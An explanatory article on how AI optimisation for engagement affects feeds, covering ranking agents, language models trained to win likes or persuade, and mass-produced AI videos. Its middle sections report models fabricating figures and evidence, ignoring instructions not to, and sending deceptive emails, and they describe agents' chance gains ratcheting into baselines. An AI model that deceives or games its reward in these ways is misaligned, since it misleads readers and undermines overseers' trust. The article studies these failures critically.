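The effects of successive launches add up for both teams. If each team launches one winning trial a week for 50 weeks and the effects simply add, the total is 77 standard deviations for the team running 10 trials a week and about 126 for the team running 100. The faster team runs ten times as many trials but finishes only 63 per cent ahead.

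A team gains more if it can also complete more rounds of trials. Ten successive rounds of 10 trials would give a gain of 15.4 standard deviations, ten times as much as a single round of 10. But a live test often takes a week or more, and writing code faster does not make users respond sooner. A team can avoid some of this delay by running live tests in parallel and launching several compatible changes that win. Ten times as many experiments should therefore produce between 1.6 and 10 times the gain, probably nearer 1.6 where live tests are the bottleneck.

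Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has used AI agents to develop changes to its recommendations. *AgentX* (2026), a report by the team that built the agents, covers three weeks in which three agent "workers" produced 374 ideas for changes. After review, 106 of these remained, 100 reached live tests and 10 did well enough for full launch. Compared with an engineer working by hand, each worker ran eight times as many experiments at once (about 12) and added 3.7 times as much user time per week.

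The agents made up for smaller gains per launch by running more experiments. By the team's figures, a launch by the agents on the main feed added about 0.07 per cent to the time people spent in the app, against roughly 0.2 per cent for an engineer's launch. The comparison comes from the system's own developers and covers only three weeks, but a gain of 3.7 times from eight times as many experiments is within the range the calculation would suggest.

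The calculation assumes that trials are independent, which favors the agents, because a hundred of their experiments may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. Without instructions to vary their ideas, YouTube's agents proposed a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11. At Meta, the first version of the agent tried eight changes of the same type in a row without success, until a person redirected it. The second version found its best model well before the end of the 1,097 runs.

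### Lucky results that look like progress

A faster search also produces more false successes. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes agents at NetEase, a Chinese technology company, that improve the feeds of its gaming-community app. The agents optimise a mixture of predicted clicks and watch time on recorded data. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,586 completed evaluations and found a weakness they call the "KEEP ratchet".

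The system could keep any change that scored above a fixed threshold in a single run and use the changed code as the starting point for later experiments. Some worthless changes will pass such a threshold by luck. As these changes accumulate, the recorded scores keep rising without a matching improvement in the ranker.

Few changes scored high enough to be kept. Only 4.7 per cent of the evaluations for one feed and 8.5 per cent for the other reached 0.001, the reference threshold Zhang and colleagues use. The system had an option to raise the threshold according to how much repeated runs vary, but it was switched off, so a single unconfirmed run could change the baseline. Lucky results could therefore enter the baseline, but the records do not show how often they did.

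Something similar may have happened at Meta, even with control runs. Each of the 325 accepted changes had to lower the objective by at least 0.0005. If all of them had been separate and lasting gains, the total would have been at least 0.16, about seven times the actual improvement of 0.0224. Many were probably alternatives to one another, since the agents tested about seven changes in parallel. Others may have been accepted by luck or may have stopped helping as the model changed. Li and colleagues say that the 325 acceptances are best read as decisions made during a search.

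This is regressional failure, so the number of experiments overstates how strongly the agents are optimising for the target. Live tests remove many false successes before launch, but they are also noisy, so a team that runs more of them will launch more changes that passed by chance unless it requires stronger evidence.

### More refinement than invention

Agents might also find new kinds of ranker, which would make extremal failure more likely, but they seem to have done so rarely so far. In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked seven combinations of language models and agent software to improve six recommendation programs, with one graphics processor and 12 hours for each attempt. The agents raised the programs' scores by 16.1 per cent on average, with most of the gain in the first six hours.

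Tian and colleagues then had a language model sort 4,425 of the agents' experiments by type.

| Type of change | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Combining several models | 59.0% |
| Adjusting numerical settings | 26.2% |
| Changing the training procedure | 6.6% |
| Changing the input features | 4.2% |
| Changing the model's structure | 3.1% |
| Changing the objective the model trains on | 1.0% |

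The first three types, which the researchers call engineering refinements, made up 91.7 per cent before rounding. When Tian and colleagues gave one of the agents ideas from published research and winning competition entries, its scores rose by a further 14 per cent on average. This suggests the agents were better at implementing ideas than at coming up with them.

The benchmark may understate what agents do inside a company. Its agents had no internet access, whereas Meta's could draw on the research literature and made several changes that the human team had never tried. The benchmark also fixed the measure of success, so its agents could change the objective only to raise a given score, while YouTube assigned its agent to rewrite the reward.

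A feed's character can also change without a new invention. In Facebook's 2018 score, a few weights determined whether a wedding photo or an angry argument came first. Tian and colleagues would classify changing such weights as adjusting numerical settings. At YouTube, adjusting four settings in the reward produced a larger gain on the local metric than any other change to the watch-page ranker.

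### Agents for advertising

Companies have built several similar systems for ads. Meta (2026) says that its Ranking Engineer Agent let early users make five proposals for better models in the time they had needed for one. Three engineers now cover eight models, whereas each model used to need two engineers. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes another agent that works on various ad-ranking models, with people checking its work at each stage.

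*RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different division of work at Kuaishou. People list the permitted types of change, a statistical rule picks the type that looks most promising, and a language model writes the code. In a seven-day live test on short-video advertising, the chosen model raised revenue by 0.534 per cent.

These systems show how widely the method has spread but provide little evidence about harmful posts, because choosing a better advertisement can raise revenue without changing which of a friend's posts a user sees.

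### What people still review

People still set the objectives and approve full launches for the feed and search systems at YouTube, Meta and NetEase. At NetEase, they also decide which candidates go to live tests. These controls limit what an agent can do by itself, but how much they protect against harm depends on what the reviewers look for.

Kuaishou's figures suggest that review before launch is mostly technical. The system rejected 268 ideas before coding, nearly two-thirds of them because of conflicts such as another experiment already using the same setting. It rejected only about three (1.2 per cent) for a weak hypothesis, a likely null result or a risk to a guardrail.

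Kuaishou's guardrails also allow exceptions. A severe decline in a protected measure blocks a change, but a moderate decline sends it to human reviewers. According to *AgentX*, they can still approve the change if the gain is "large enough to justify the externality". Facebook's managers had a similar rule in 2020. They would limit engagement signals only if doing so did not lower the engagement score too much.

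In one of Kuaishou's launches, the agents tried to increase watch time by giving more weight to what people do after a video, such as sharing, saving or replaying it. The team recognised that bait can also produce these actions. The first version gave a weak and unreliable gain in watch time, and the number of active devices and the variety of content fell slightly. The evaluation agent suggested that noisy or bait-like behaviour was a likely cause.

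The second version added what the team calls a "quality gate", based the ranking more on viewing time, and varied the weight according to how active a user was. Watch time rose by 0.071 per cent, and the team says the user-experience guardrails stayed stable. But the published formula for the gate only sets a minimum for the same score, which is based on sharing, saving and replaying. It ignores videos that prompt few of these actions, and would let through a bait video that thousands of people share. The agents corrected a proxy that was not raising watch time enough, and nobody has published evidence that the gate removed bait videos.

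The small declines that a guardrail allows can also add up over many changes. NetEase's rule for offline tests compares each candidate with the current version of the ranker, so the allowance resets after every accepted change. Suppose a platform uses the same kind of rule for live launches and lets each one increase user reports by up to 0.5 per cent. Twenty launches could then increase reports by about 10.5 per cent without breaking the rule. This would take ten years at two launches a year, but only one year at twenty. Comparing each new version with an old one that the company keeps running for a small group of users would prevent this.

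### The missing measurements

Published accounts of these systems cover engagement in much more detail than harm. Zhang and colleagues report nine launches at NetEase, eight of which raised total viewing time by 1.0 to 1.7 per cent. The other two main measures were the share of users who viewed content and the number of views. Wang and colleagues give no figures for borderline videos, misinformation or complaints. Li and colleagues acknowledge, in a checklist attached to their paper, that they have not yet concretely discussed risks such as a badly specified reward.

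The lack of harm figures does not show that the redesigns caused harm. The gains at YouTube were small. If their effects simply add, all seven launches on the watch page together raised the YouTube-wide metric by about 0.2 per cent. Hiding toxic posts reduced daily time on Facebook by about 9 per cent in the six-week experiment of 2022. The platforms and measures differ, but changing what people see can evidently affect their behaviour far more than these redesigns have.

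There is good evidence that agents speed up the search for higher scores, though by less than the number of experiments suggests. They may also speed up a proxy failure, depending on what the scores leave out, but the companies have not published enough to tell. YouTube could test this with its existing tools. Its agents rank candidates by the metrics in their instructions, in order of importance, and record live results in the journal. If YouTube added a survey of viewers' satisfaction and a count of views of borderline videos to those metrics, the agents could look for rankers that raise satisfaction and reduce borderline views. At 100 experiments a week, they might find such rankers sooner than engineers would.

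## Language models trained to win an audience

The agents at YouTube and Meta change how a platform ranks content, not the content itself. Other language models write the content, and anyone who can count likes can train such a model to get more of them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this training also makes a model less truthful. El and Zou, both at Stanford University, presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He used the name of an ancient god, said to have demanded child sacrifice, for competition in which each competitor pursues its own advantage and everyone ends up worse off.

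### How a post wins

El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 8 billion parameters each. For the social media task, they used 1,024 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". For each training article, each model wrote two posts, reasoning before each one in text that readers did not see.

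The readers were also simulated. According to *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters whose biographies came from a dataset of film characters. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read both posts, wrote its thoughts and chose the post it would like, and the majority decided the winner. There was no ranker, since every reader saw both posts.

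The researchers compared two ways of learning from these votes. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they kept the winning post with its reasoning, threw the other away, and trained the model to make output like the winner more probable. A bare vote doesn't show which part of a post worked, so the second method, *text feedback*, also trained the model to predict what the 20 readers had written about the two posts. Training then minimised a sum of two errors:

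error = error in reproducing the winner + λ × error in predicting the readers' comments

El and Zou set λ to 1. Both methods train the model only lightly, because it learns from the better of just two posts and goes through the articles once. A training run took one to two hours on a single graphics processor, so the cost would deter few people on a platform that pays for views.

For the test, the trained and untrained models wrote posts about the second set of articles. The simulated readers chose between the posts, and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked them for two kinds of harm. For "disinformation", it checked whether a post introduced numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the prompt. For encouragement of harm, it checked whether a post encouraged or glamorised unsafe, harmful or illegal acts, such as violence or dangerous stunts. El and Zou ran each check three times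 and averaged the results.

### The rates behind the percentages

The paper's headline result for social media is 7.5 per cent more engagement, with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more promotion of harmful behaviour. All three figures come from Qwen trained with text feedback.

| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Posts with unsupported numbers | Posts encouraging harm |
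|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

Trained Qwen won 57.5 per cent of the votes against untrained Qwen, and the "7.5 per cent" is the amount above an even split. In a sample of 1,024 posts, the other two figures mean that posts with unsupported numbers rose from about 17 to 49, and posts encouraging harm from about 16 to 19. The increase of three posts could easily be due to chance, but the increase of 32 probably isn't.

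Llama also won more likes after training, but it introduced unsupported numbers 15 per cent less often with one method and 29 per cent less often with the other. Even after training, Qwen introduced them less often than Llama had at the start. Qwen's increase of 188.6 per cent is therefore high in large part because its starting rate was low. The same rise of 3.1 percentage points from Llama's starting rate would have been an increase of 40 per cent.

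In sales, Llama's trained pitches won about 56 per cent of simulated purchases, and Qwen's won barely more than half. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to at most 2.6 per cent for Llama and from 0.9 to at most 1.4 per cent for Qwen. In elections, trained models won 52 to 55 per cent of votes. Populist language rose by 6 to 13 per cent from a base of about a quarter of campaign statements, and the use of unsupported numbers rose by 22 to 27 per cent from a base of 5 to 6 per cent.

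### A second audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again beat the untrained ones in every social media comparison, with 52 to 56 per cent of the votes, but most of the harm disappeared. Qwen with text feedback still put unsupported numbers in more of its posts (4.79 per cent, up from 2.70), but the rate fell for the other three combinations of model and method. Encouragement of harm fell in three of the four combinations and rose by 2 per cent in the fourth.

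Across both audiences, engagement rose in all eight social media tests, and unsupported numbers rose in three of them. El and Zou acknowledge that their results for disinformation and encouragement of harm depend on how one describes the audience, whereas populist language and misrepresentation in sales rose on average with both audiences. The disinformation result is therefore among the paper's least robust, although it is the most widely quoted and the most relevant to social media feeds.

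The second audience also shows roughly how noisy the rates are. The prompt for writing posts did not describe the readers, so the untrained models should have had the same rates in both experiments. Yet Qwen's rate of unsupported numbers was 1.66 per cent in one and 2.70 per cent in the other, and Llama's was 7.78 and 5.86 per cent. This variation comes from the posts, so averaging three checks does not remove it. A commenter on Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of the headline figures, and "roughly two to three times as many" would describe Qwen's result with text feedback more fairly.

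With text feedback, the rates for both models ended between 4.8 and 5.7 per cent with both audiences, though they had started anywhere from 1.7 to 7.8 per cent. Perhaps the simulated readers liked a certain amount of concrete detail, and training moved each model towards that amount. Qwen did this by adding figures, which it sometimes got wrong.

In one of the paper's examples, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths. Untrained Qwen wrote a post with no numbers. After rejection fine-tuning, it correctly gave the toll as at least 78 dead and 180 injured, and after text feedback, it wrote that the bomb had killed 80. The readers voted on the posts without seeing the article, so they could not have favoured 78 over 80 for its accuracy.

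### Readers, detector and instruction

According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, using a few simulated personas to represent a large human audience is a significant limitation. El and Zou did test their sales pitches on 38 people, who made 925 choices between descriptions by a trained and an untrained model. Participants picked the trained model's description 56.2 per cent of the time, close to the simulated result, so the gain in approval seems to carry over to humans, at least for sales. El and Zou did not run the same test on social media posts, where readers might know the true death toll or see a correction in the replies. They expect that real readers could penalise fabrication.

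They also suggest that simulated readers may prefer writing that resembles their own. When they trained GPT-4o-mini, the model that had played the readers, its social media posts gained 1.7 points with rejection fine-tuning and lost 1.0 with text feedback. This would fit with Qwen having gained partly by learning the readers' style, which GPT-4o-mini already had. But GPT-4o-mini's sales pitches gained up to 8.1 points, so shared style can't be the whole explanation.

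The detector counts a post as disinformation if it adds a true figure from elsewhere, but not if it invents a quotation without a number. People who checked 20 social media posts agreed with GPT-4o on 18. This shows that GPT-4o applied the definition fairly well, but not that the added numbers were false. It did worse on encouragement of harm, missing four of the ten posts that people had flagged. If it missed the same share before and after training, the true rates are higher than the table shows, but the percentage changes are about right.

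The prompt always included an instruction to stay faithful to the facts. This was unlikely to prevent the increase, because training rewarded the winning post whether or not it followed the instruction. El and Zou give no results for models trained without the instruction, so it may still have limited the increase. Other safeguards depended on the subject, as OpenAI's service refused to train GPT-4o-mini on the election material but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

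### Training a model to persuade a jury

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied a related question with heavier training and a better test for fabrication. Their experiment concerns persuasion in conversation rather than likes, so it is not a replication. They used records of 1,221 historical trials at the Old Bailey in London, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a larger Qwen model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Any evidence the prosecutor cited that was not on the list was a fabrication, whether or not it involved a number.

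Before training, the smallest prosecutor (4 billion parameters) raised a sceptical juror's belief in the defendant's guilt from 10 per cent to 59 per cent on average. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it raised that belief to 96 per cent, and its fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. At the end of training, it used false evidence in nearly every trial with a sceptical juror, compared with 73 per cent of trials with a neutral one. Fabrication also increased when the researchers tested the trained models in conversations about selling a house and improving a patient's diet.

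Some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so training could reinforce whichever were easiest for the model. The prosecutors also got worse at recognising their own fabrications during training, which suggests that they sometimes made false claims they could not identify as false.

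Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- **Instructions.** A prompt that defined permitted and forbidden strategies reduced the use of forbidden ones by 6 per cent in one model and 14 per cent in the other. The benefit faded during training. The models' reasoning listed the prohibitions, and their arguments broke them anyway.
- **Practice in spotting fabrications.** The models became almost perfect at it and went on using forbidden strategies about as often.
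- **Penalties.** Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy cut their number by more than half. Persuasiveness then rose by only about a quarter, whereas training without penalties had raised it by three-quarters in the smaller model and more than doubled it in the larger one. The penalties worked better against coercion than against distortion of the facts.

This supports El and Zou's claim that an instruction is a weak defence when the reward favours the opposite behaviour, a problem that also applies to chatbots trained on user approval. It also shows that a developer who changes the reward can recover much of the loss, though the model becomes less persuasive. The main caveat is that one language model played the juror, identified the forbidden strategies and imposed the penalties, so any forbidden strategy it failed to recognise went unpunished.

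Commercial competition may lead models to make false claims even without such training. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails that 13 leading language models sent each other while running rival vending-machine businesses in a simulation. A classifier labelled 12.6 per cent as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, which the researchers could check against the simulator's records. The models' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, but a model's ranking by profit did not predict how often it sent them. The models had no audience to please, so the study bears on El and Zou's result only indirectly.

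### Rewriting pages for a fixed ranker

People who want attention can also have an unmodified model rewrite their material for a particular ranker. Marketers already do this to get web pages cited by AI search assistants. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when many authors do it repeatedly. The simulation covers product descriptions, web pages, news and debate texts rather than social media posts, but the simulated authors are in much the same position as a page owner who studies a feed.

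It starts with 20 queries in each of six domains and five to ten documents per query. Each of the 20 rounds then has four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times in shuffled order, and the simulation averages the ranks. This ranker never changes.
2. A statistical model compares the top tenth of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings and number of citations. It picks the five that best separate winners from losers.
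3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrites a random 29 per cent or so of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. The prompt tells it to preserve the facts and invent nothing.
4. In every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The table compares results at the start and at round 20, averaged over five runs. "Similarity" is the average likeness of documents that answer the same query, where 1 means identical. The last column is the correlation between a document's closeness to the winning features and its quality.

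| Domain | Similarity | Quality | Correlation of winning features with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.731 → 0.720 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.110 → 0.063 |
| Video games | 0.334 → 0.348 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.129 → 0.062 |
| Books | 0.406 → 0.419 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.022 → 0.004 |
| Web | 0.513 → 0.517 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.202 → 0.095 |
| News | 0.517 → 0.524 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.164 → 0.060 |
| Debate | 0.626 → 0.628 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.104 → 0.039 |

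The "CH" in CHASE stands for "content homogenization", but documents became only slightly more alike in five domains, and slightly less alike in retail. Quality rose a little in retail, fell most in books, and otherwise barely moved. The correlation between the winning features and quality weakened in every domain, by 0.068 on average. Those features therefore became a less reliable sign of a good document, even though overall quality was about the same as before.

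The correlation was weak from the start and did not fall steadily. In news it was 0.191 in round 15, above its starting value, so a simulation that stopped there would have shown an improvement. A control experiment is better evidence that the ranker caused the decline. In the main experiment, the correlation fell by 0.104 in news, 0.047 in retail and 0.065 in debate. When Gao, Su and colleagues had documents rewritten towards randomly chosen features instead, it fell by 0.036 in news and rose slightly in retail and debate. In debate, however, the control started at only 0.009, so there was almost no correlation to lose.

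GPT-5.4-mini mostly kept to the facts, as instructed. In an audit of 3,472 rewrites, a separate model found fabrication in 3.4 per cent, and the share that passed did not decline over the rounds. But the audit compared each rewrite only with the previous version, so fabrications could accumulate. A document that never won would be rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. If each rewrite had an independent 3.4 per cent chance of adding a fabrication, nearly one in five such documents would end up containing at least one.

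### Changing the writer or changing the pool

El and Zou's training changed the model itself. The changes in its writing carried over to articles it had never seen, and they would persist until somebody retrained it. In CHASE, only the documents changed, while the ranker and the rewriting model, GPT-5.4-mini, stayed the same. If authors stopped trying to rank higher, GPT-5.4-mini would write as it did before, but the rewritten documents would remain in the pool and the ranker would continue to misrank them.

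A developer can penalise fabrication in the training reward, as Wei and colleagues did. But a platform whose ranker is being exploited doesn't control the models that content authors use, so it has to change its ranking criteria. CHASE cannot show how well that works, because its ranker never learns, whereas a feed's ranker keeps learning from engagement.

CHASE illustrates adversarial failure. Its simulated authors want visibility and copy whatever features distinguish the winners. The simulation builds in this behaviour, so it provides evidence about the consequences but not about how many real authors act this way. The simulated authors also get unusually clear information about what wins. After every round they receive a list of five features and target values, whereas BuzzFeed and the Polish parties had to work out what Facebook favoured from their own traffic.

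El and Zou's result for Qwen fits causal failure best. A writer who reads an article closely tends to write a detailed and accurate post, so detail and accuracy normally go together. If readers like detail, training can add detail without adding accuracy, and readers who cannot see the article cannot tell the difference when they vote. Regressional failure alone would not make posts less truthful than before. Extremal failure is also possible, but El and Zou checked the posts only before and after training, so their results cannot show a turning point.

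Llama's posts won more likes with fewer unsupported numbers, so approval and accuracy need not conflict. In the simple model, the harm per unit of engagement had a different sign for the two language models, even though both had the same articles, readers and instruction.

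## AI-generated posts on platforms that pay for views

Someone who wants an audience can publish many AI-made posts on a real platform and copy the ones that draw attention. They don't need to retrain a language model, as El and Zou did with their simulated readers. The platform's ranker recommends popular posts to more people, and many platforms also pay creators based on how many views they get. People often call these cheap, mass-produced posts "slop". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of what people mean by that word, describes TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram as funding slop through their payment programmes while developing their own AI tools for making content.

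### Publish many, copy the winner

In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) studied this way of working for the research group AI Forensics. They looked for accounts whose ten latest posts were all AI imagery. Some of these accounts repeat one idea, such as realistic footage of Donald Trump as a toddler, with small changes each time. Others try many subjects and follow trends. A channel owner doesn't need to know why a video attracts viewers. Báo Hà Tĩnh, a Vietnamese newspaper, describes how an owner can test dozens or hundreds of variants by changing the setting, dialogue or characters, and then make more of whichever version draws an audience.

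YouTube tutorials teach people how to make AI videos for children. A speaker in a discussion at Brookings (2026), a US think tank, summed up their advice as "make them at scale and something will trend".

The cost of a post determines how many variants are worth trying. Suppose a platform pays $2 per thousand views and one idea in a hundred catches on. A poster publishes a batch of variants all at once. If at least one catches on, the batch gets a million views, worth $2,000. A second success adds nothing, because it competes for the same audience, and the failures get no views. The first post is then worth 1 per cent of $2,000, or $20. Each further post is worth slightly less, because another post in the batch may already have succeeded:

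value of the nth post = $20 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

Adding another post to the batch is profitable as long as this value exceeds the cost of making one. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with half the payment.

| Cost per post | Posts worth making at $2 per thousand views | Chance that at least one catches on | Posts worth making at $1 per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0 | – | 0 |
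| $10 | 69 | 50% | 0 |
| $1 | 299 | 95% | 230 |
| $0.10 | 528 | 99.5% | 459 |

Posting changes most when the cost falls below $20, because people who would have posted nothing now post dozens of variants. A further hundredfold drop in cost, from $10 to 10 cents, multiplies the number of variants by less than eight. But it also raises the expected profit per batch from about $310 to about $1,940, which would attract more posters.

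Halving the payment drives out a poster who spends $10 on each post but barely affects one who spends 10 cents. A general cut in payments would therefore hurt people who put work into their videos more than it would hurt AI content farms. To discourage the farms, a platform has to identify them and withhold their payments.

### What the successful channels earn

The $2 per thousand views in the example is close to estimates for real channels. The *AI Slop Report*, from the video-editing software company Kapwing, covers the most popular YouTube channels in each country as of October 2025. The AI channel with the most views, India's Bandar Apna Dost, had more than 500 videos of a realistic monkey in human situations, many of them variations on the same set-up. The videos had 2.07 billion views and might earn $4.25 million a year, or about $2.05 per thousand views. The earnings estimate comes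 from the statistics site Social Blade, which multiplies views by an average rate. It isn't publicly known how much YouTube paid the channel, if anything.

According to Daily Dot, Kapwing found that 278 of 15,000 popular channels posted only AI slop, and estimated their combined income at $117 million a year. The Decoder reports that the top ten accounted for $33.6 million of this. The survey covered only channels that were already popular, so it does not measure what a typical poster earns. According to The Decoder, the journalist Max Read has observed that most producers live in middle-income countries, such as India, Kenya and Ukraine, where YouTube can pay more than the median wage.

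Some posters also make money elsewhere. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel with 2.02 billion views from 140 videos, has a profile link that appears to earn it commission from an online shop.

### Facebook's AI images in 2023

Earlier AI image farms on Facebook depended heavily on income from outside the platform. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The pages had a median of 81,000 followers. Log cabins and houses were the most common subject, followed by children, wood carvings and Jesus. Spam pages used the pictures to send people to websites full of advertisements, and scam pages tried to sell products that did not exist or to obtain personal details. The study also found signs that several pages older than the image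 generators had started posting more often as they switched to AI images.

One AI-generated picture of a kitchen got 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023, making it one of the most viewed posts on Facebook. Facebook's ranking system probably helped it spread. Between mid-2021 and that quarter, the share of feed views that came from recommended sources, which the user had no connection to, rose from 8 to 24 per cent. DiResta and Goldstein began to see more AI images in their own feeds after clicking on some for their research. They suspect that Facebook promoted the images because it expected people to engage with them, but they could not observe the ranking.

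### How much of a feed is AI-generated

Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and classified the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos. It counted 104 as AI-generated and 165 as "brainrot", its word for compulsive nonsense, which people can also make without AI. The first 16 were neither. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* describes a similar test on TikTok in May 2026, in which the company classified 294 of 500 videos as AI slop.

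Two other counts come from sources that do not sell video software. For a New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026), reporters watched popular children's channels and then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. Stanusch and colleagues counted AI imagery in the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #health, #history and #trump in Spain, Germany and Poland. They used search results rather than feeds because a feed depends heavily on what its user has watched.

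| Count | Sample | AI-generated share |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | TikTok search results | About 25% |
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | Instagram search results | 3 to 5% |
| Kapwing, October 2025 | First 500 YouTube Shorts on a new account | 21% |
| The Star, early 2026 | One 15-minute YouTube session after a children's video | Over 40% |
| Kapwing, May 2026 | First 500 TikTok videos on a new account | 59% |

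These figures do not form a trend, because the highest and lowest come from different platforms and the children's figure is for one session, not an average. Kapwing's two tests also used different categories. The YouTube figure covers AI-generated videos, while The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* reports that the TikTok figure also includes low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voices. The Instagram figure is a range because the AI Forensics report is inconsistent. Its text gives 4.9 per cent, but its table lists 19 posts among 690, or 2.8 per cent.

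In a test with one new account, lingering on a video to decide whether AI made it may cause the ranker to show more like it, so 500 videos from that account are not 500 independent observations. Using several accounts and watching every video for the same time would give a better estimate.

The share of AI content also varied widely by subject. In the German search results, about 40 per cent of TikTok videos for #history contained AI imagery, compared with 13 to 17 per cent for #health. Instagram's low figure may partly reflect its mixture of photos and short videos. These counts make it plausible that new users of YouTube Shorts and TikTok see a substantial amount of AI-generated content without looking for it.

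None of this shows that AI posts do better than human ones, because AI posts could also fill a feed through their numbers alone. Kapwing acknowledges that only Google can tell which explanation is right for YouTube. On TikTok, Stanusch and colleagues found that users shared videos with AI imagery about 1.15 times as often as other videos, but the AI videos did not rank clearly higher or lower in the search results. The sample leaves out posts that never reached the search results, which would include most of a content farm's failures. The best available comparison therefore suggests a small advantage per successful post, which would be enough for a poster whose failures cost almost nothing.

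### How ranking changes what people post

Most feed experiments measure how ranking affects readers. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) argues that these experiments miss an effect on posters. Ranking rewards some messages, posters learn what spreads, and the supply of messages gradually changes for everyone, including people whose own feeds are not ranked. On this view, ranking could do serious damage despite the null results of the 2020 experiments, which changed only readers' feeds.

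The best evidence that rewards teach people to post differently predates the AI boom. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained software to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. They then tested whether likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets predicted more outrage on that user's next day of tweeting, controlling for factors such as tweeting frequency and follower count.

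Doubling the feedback predicted 2 to 3 per cent more tweets expressing outrage. The effect was smaller for users who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

Brady and colleagues then tested whether feedback causes the change, using 240 people across two experiments. Participants repeatedly chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet to "post" on a simulated Twitter, and had an incentive to collect likes. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it increasingly often. In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead. People evidently adapt to whatever wins approval, so a platform might improve behaviour by changing what it rewards. Ceylan and Wood (2026) report in *From likes to trusts* that feedback in the form of "trusts" reduces misinformation.

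Brady's experiments support one step of Clementson's argument but don't establish all of it. Participants knew their task was to collect likes, and they chose among tweets they hadn't written. The likes also came, or supposedly came, from people rather than a ranker. A ranker influences how many people see a tweet and therefore how many can like it, but users would learn some of the same lessons from a chronological feed with a like button. To measure the ranker's contribution, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole community, posters included, and track what its members wrote.

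AI content farms need much less learning than individual users do. A person who discovers that outrage gets likes still has to be willing to write it, and many will change their posts only a little. A farm can try 500 formulas and drop 499 of them overnight. This is adversarial failure with a faster search for what gets views, and it can produce outrage or images of log cabins, depending on what the audience rewards.

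### Dull, deceptive and harmful posts

Much of what these farms produce is dull but not dangerous. Videos of a cabin that doesn't exist or a monkey in a kitchen waste some of viewers' time and crowd out other people's work. This could still be a proxy failure if viewers regret the time or advertisers object to appearing beside such videos.

Photorealistic AI content does not always deceive viewers. Over 80 per cent of the AI content that Stanusch and colleagues found was photorealistic, but few people will mistake a toddler version of Trump for a real child. On Facebook, however, commenters congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting, and scam accounts sometimes approached such commenters for personal information.

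Deception can also begin after the original post. A YouTube channel that specialises in artificial explosions published a clip of what looked like a nuclear blast and disclosed that it was AI-made. Someone later posted the clip on TikTok without the disclosure and presented it as real footage from Iran.

Videos for young children are harder to classify, because a garbled alphabet lesson that an adult would dismiss as poor quality may mislead a three-year-old. The Next Web reports that Kapwing classified 57 per cent of the videos in TikTok's children's category as slop, the highest share of any category.

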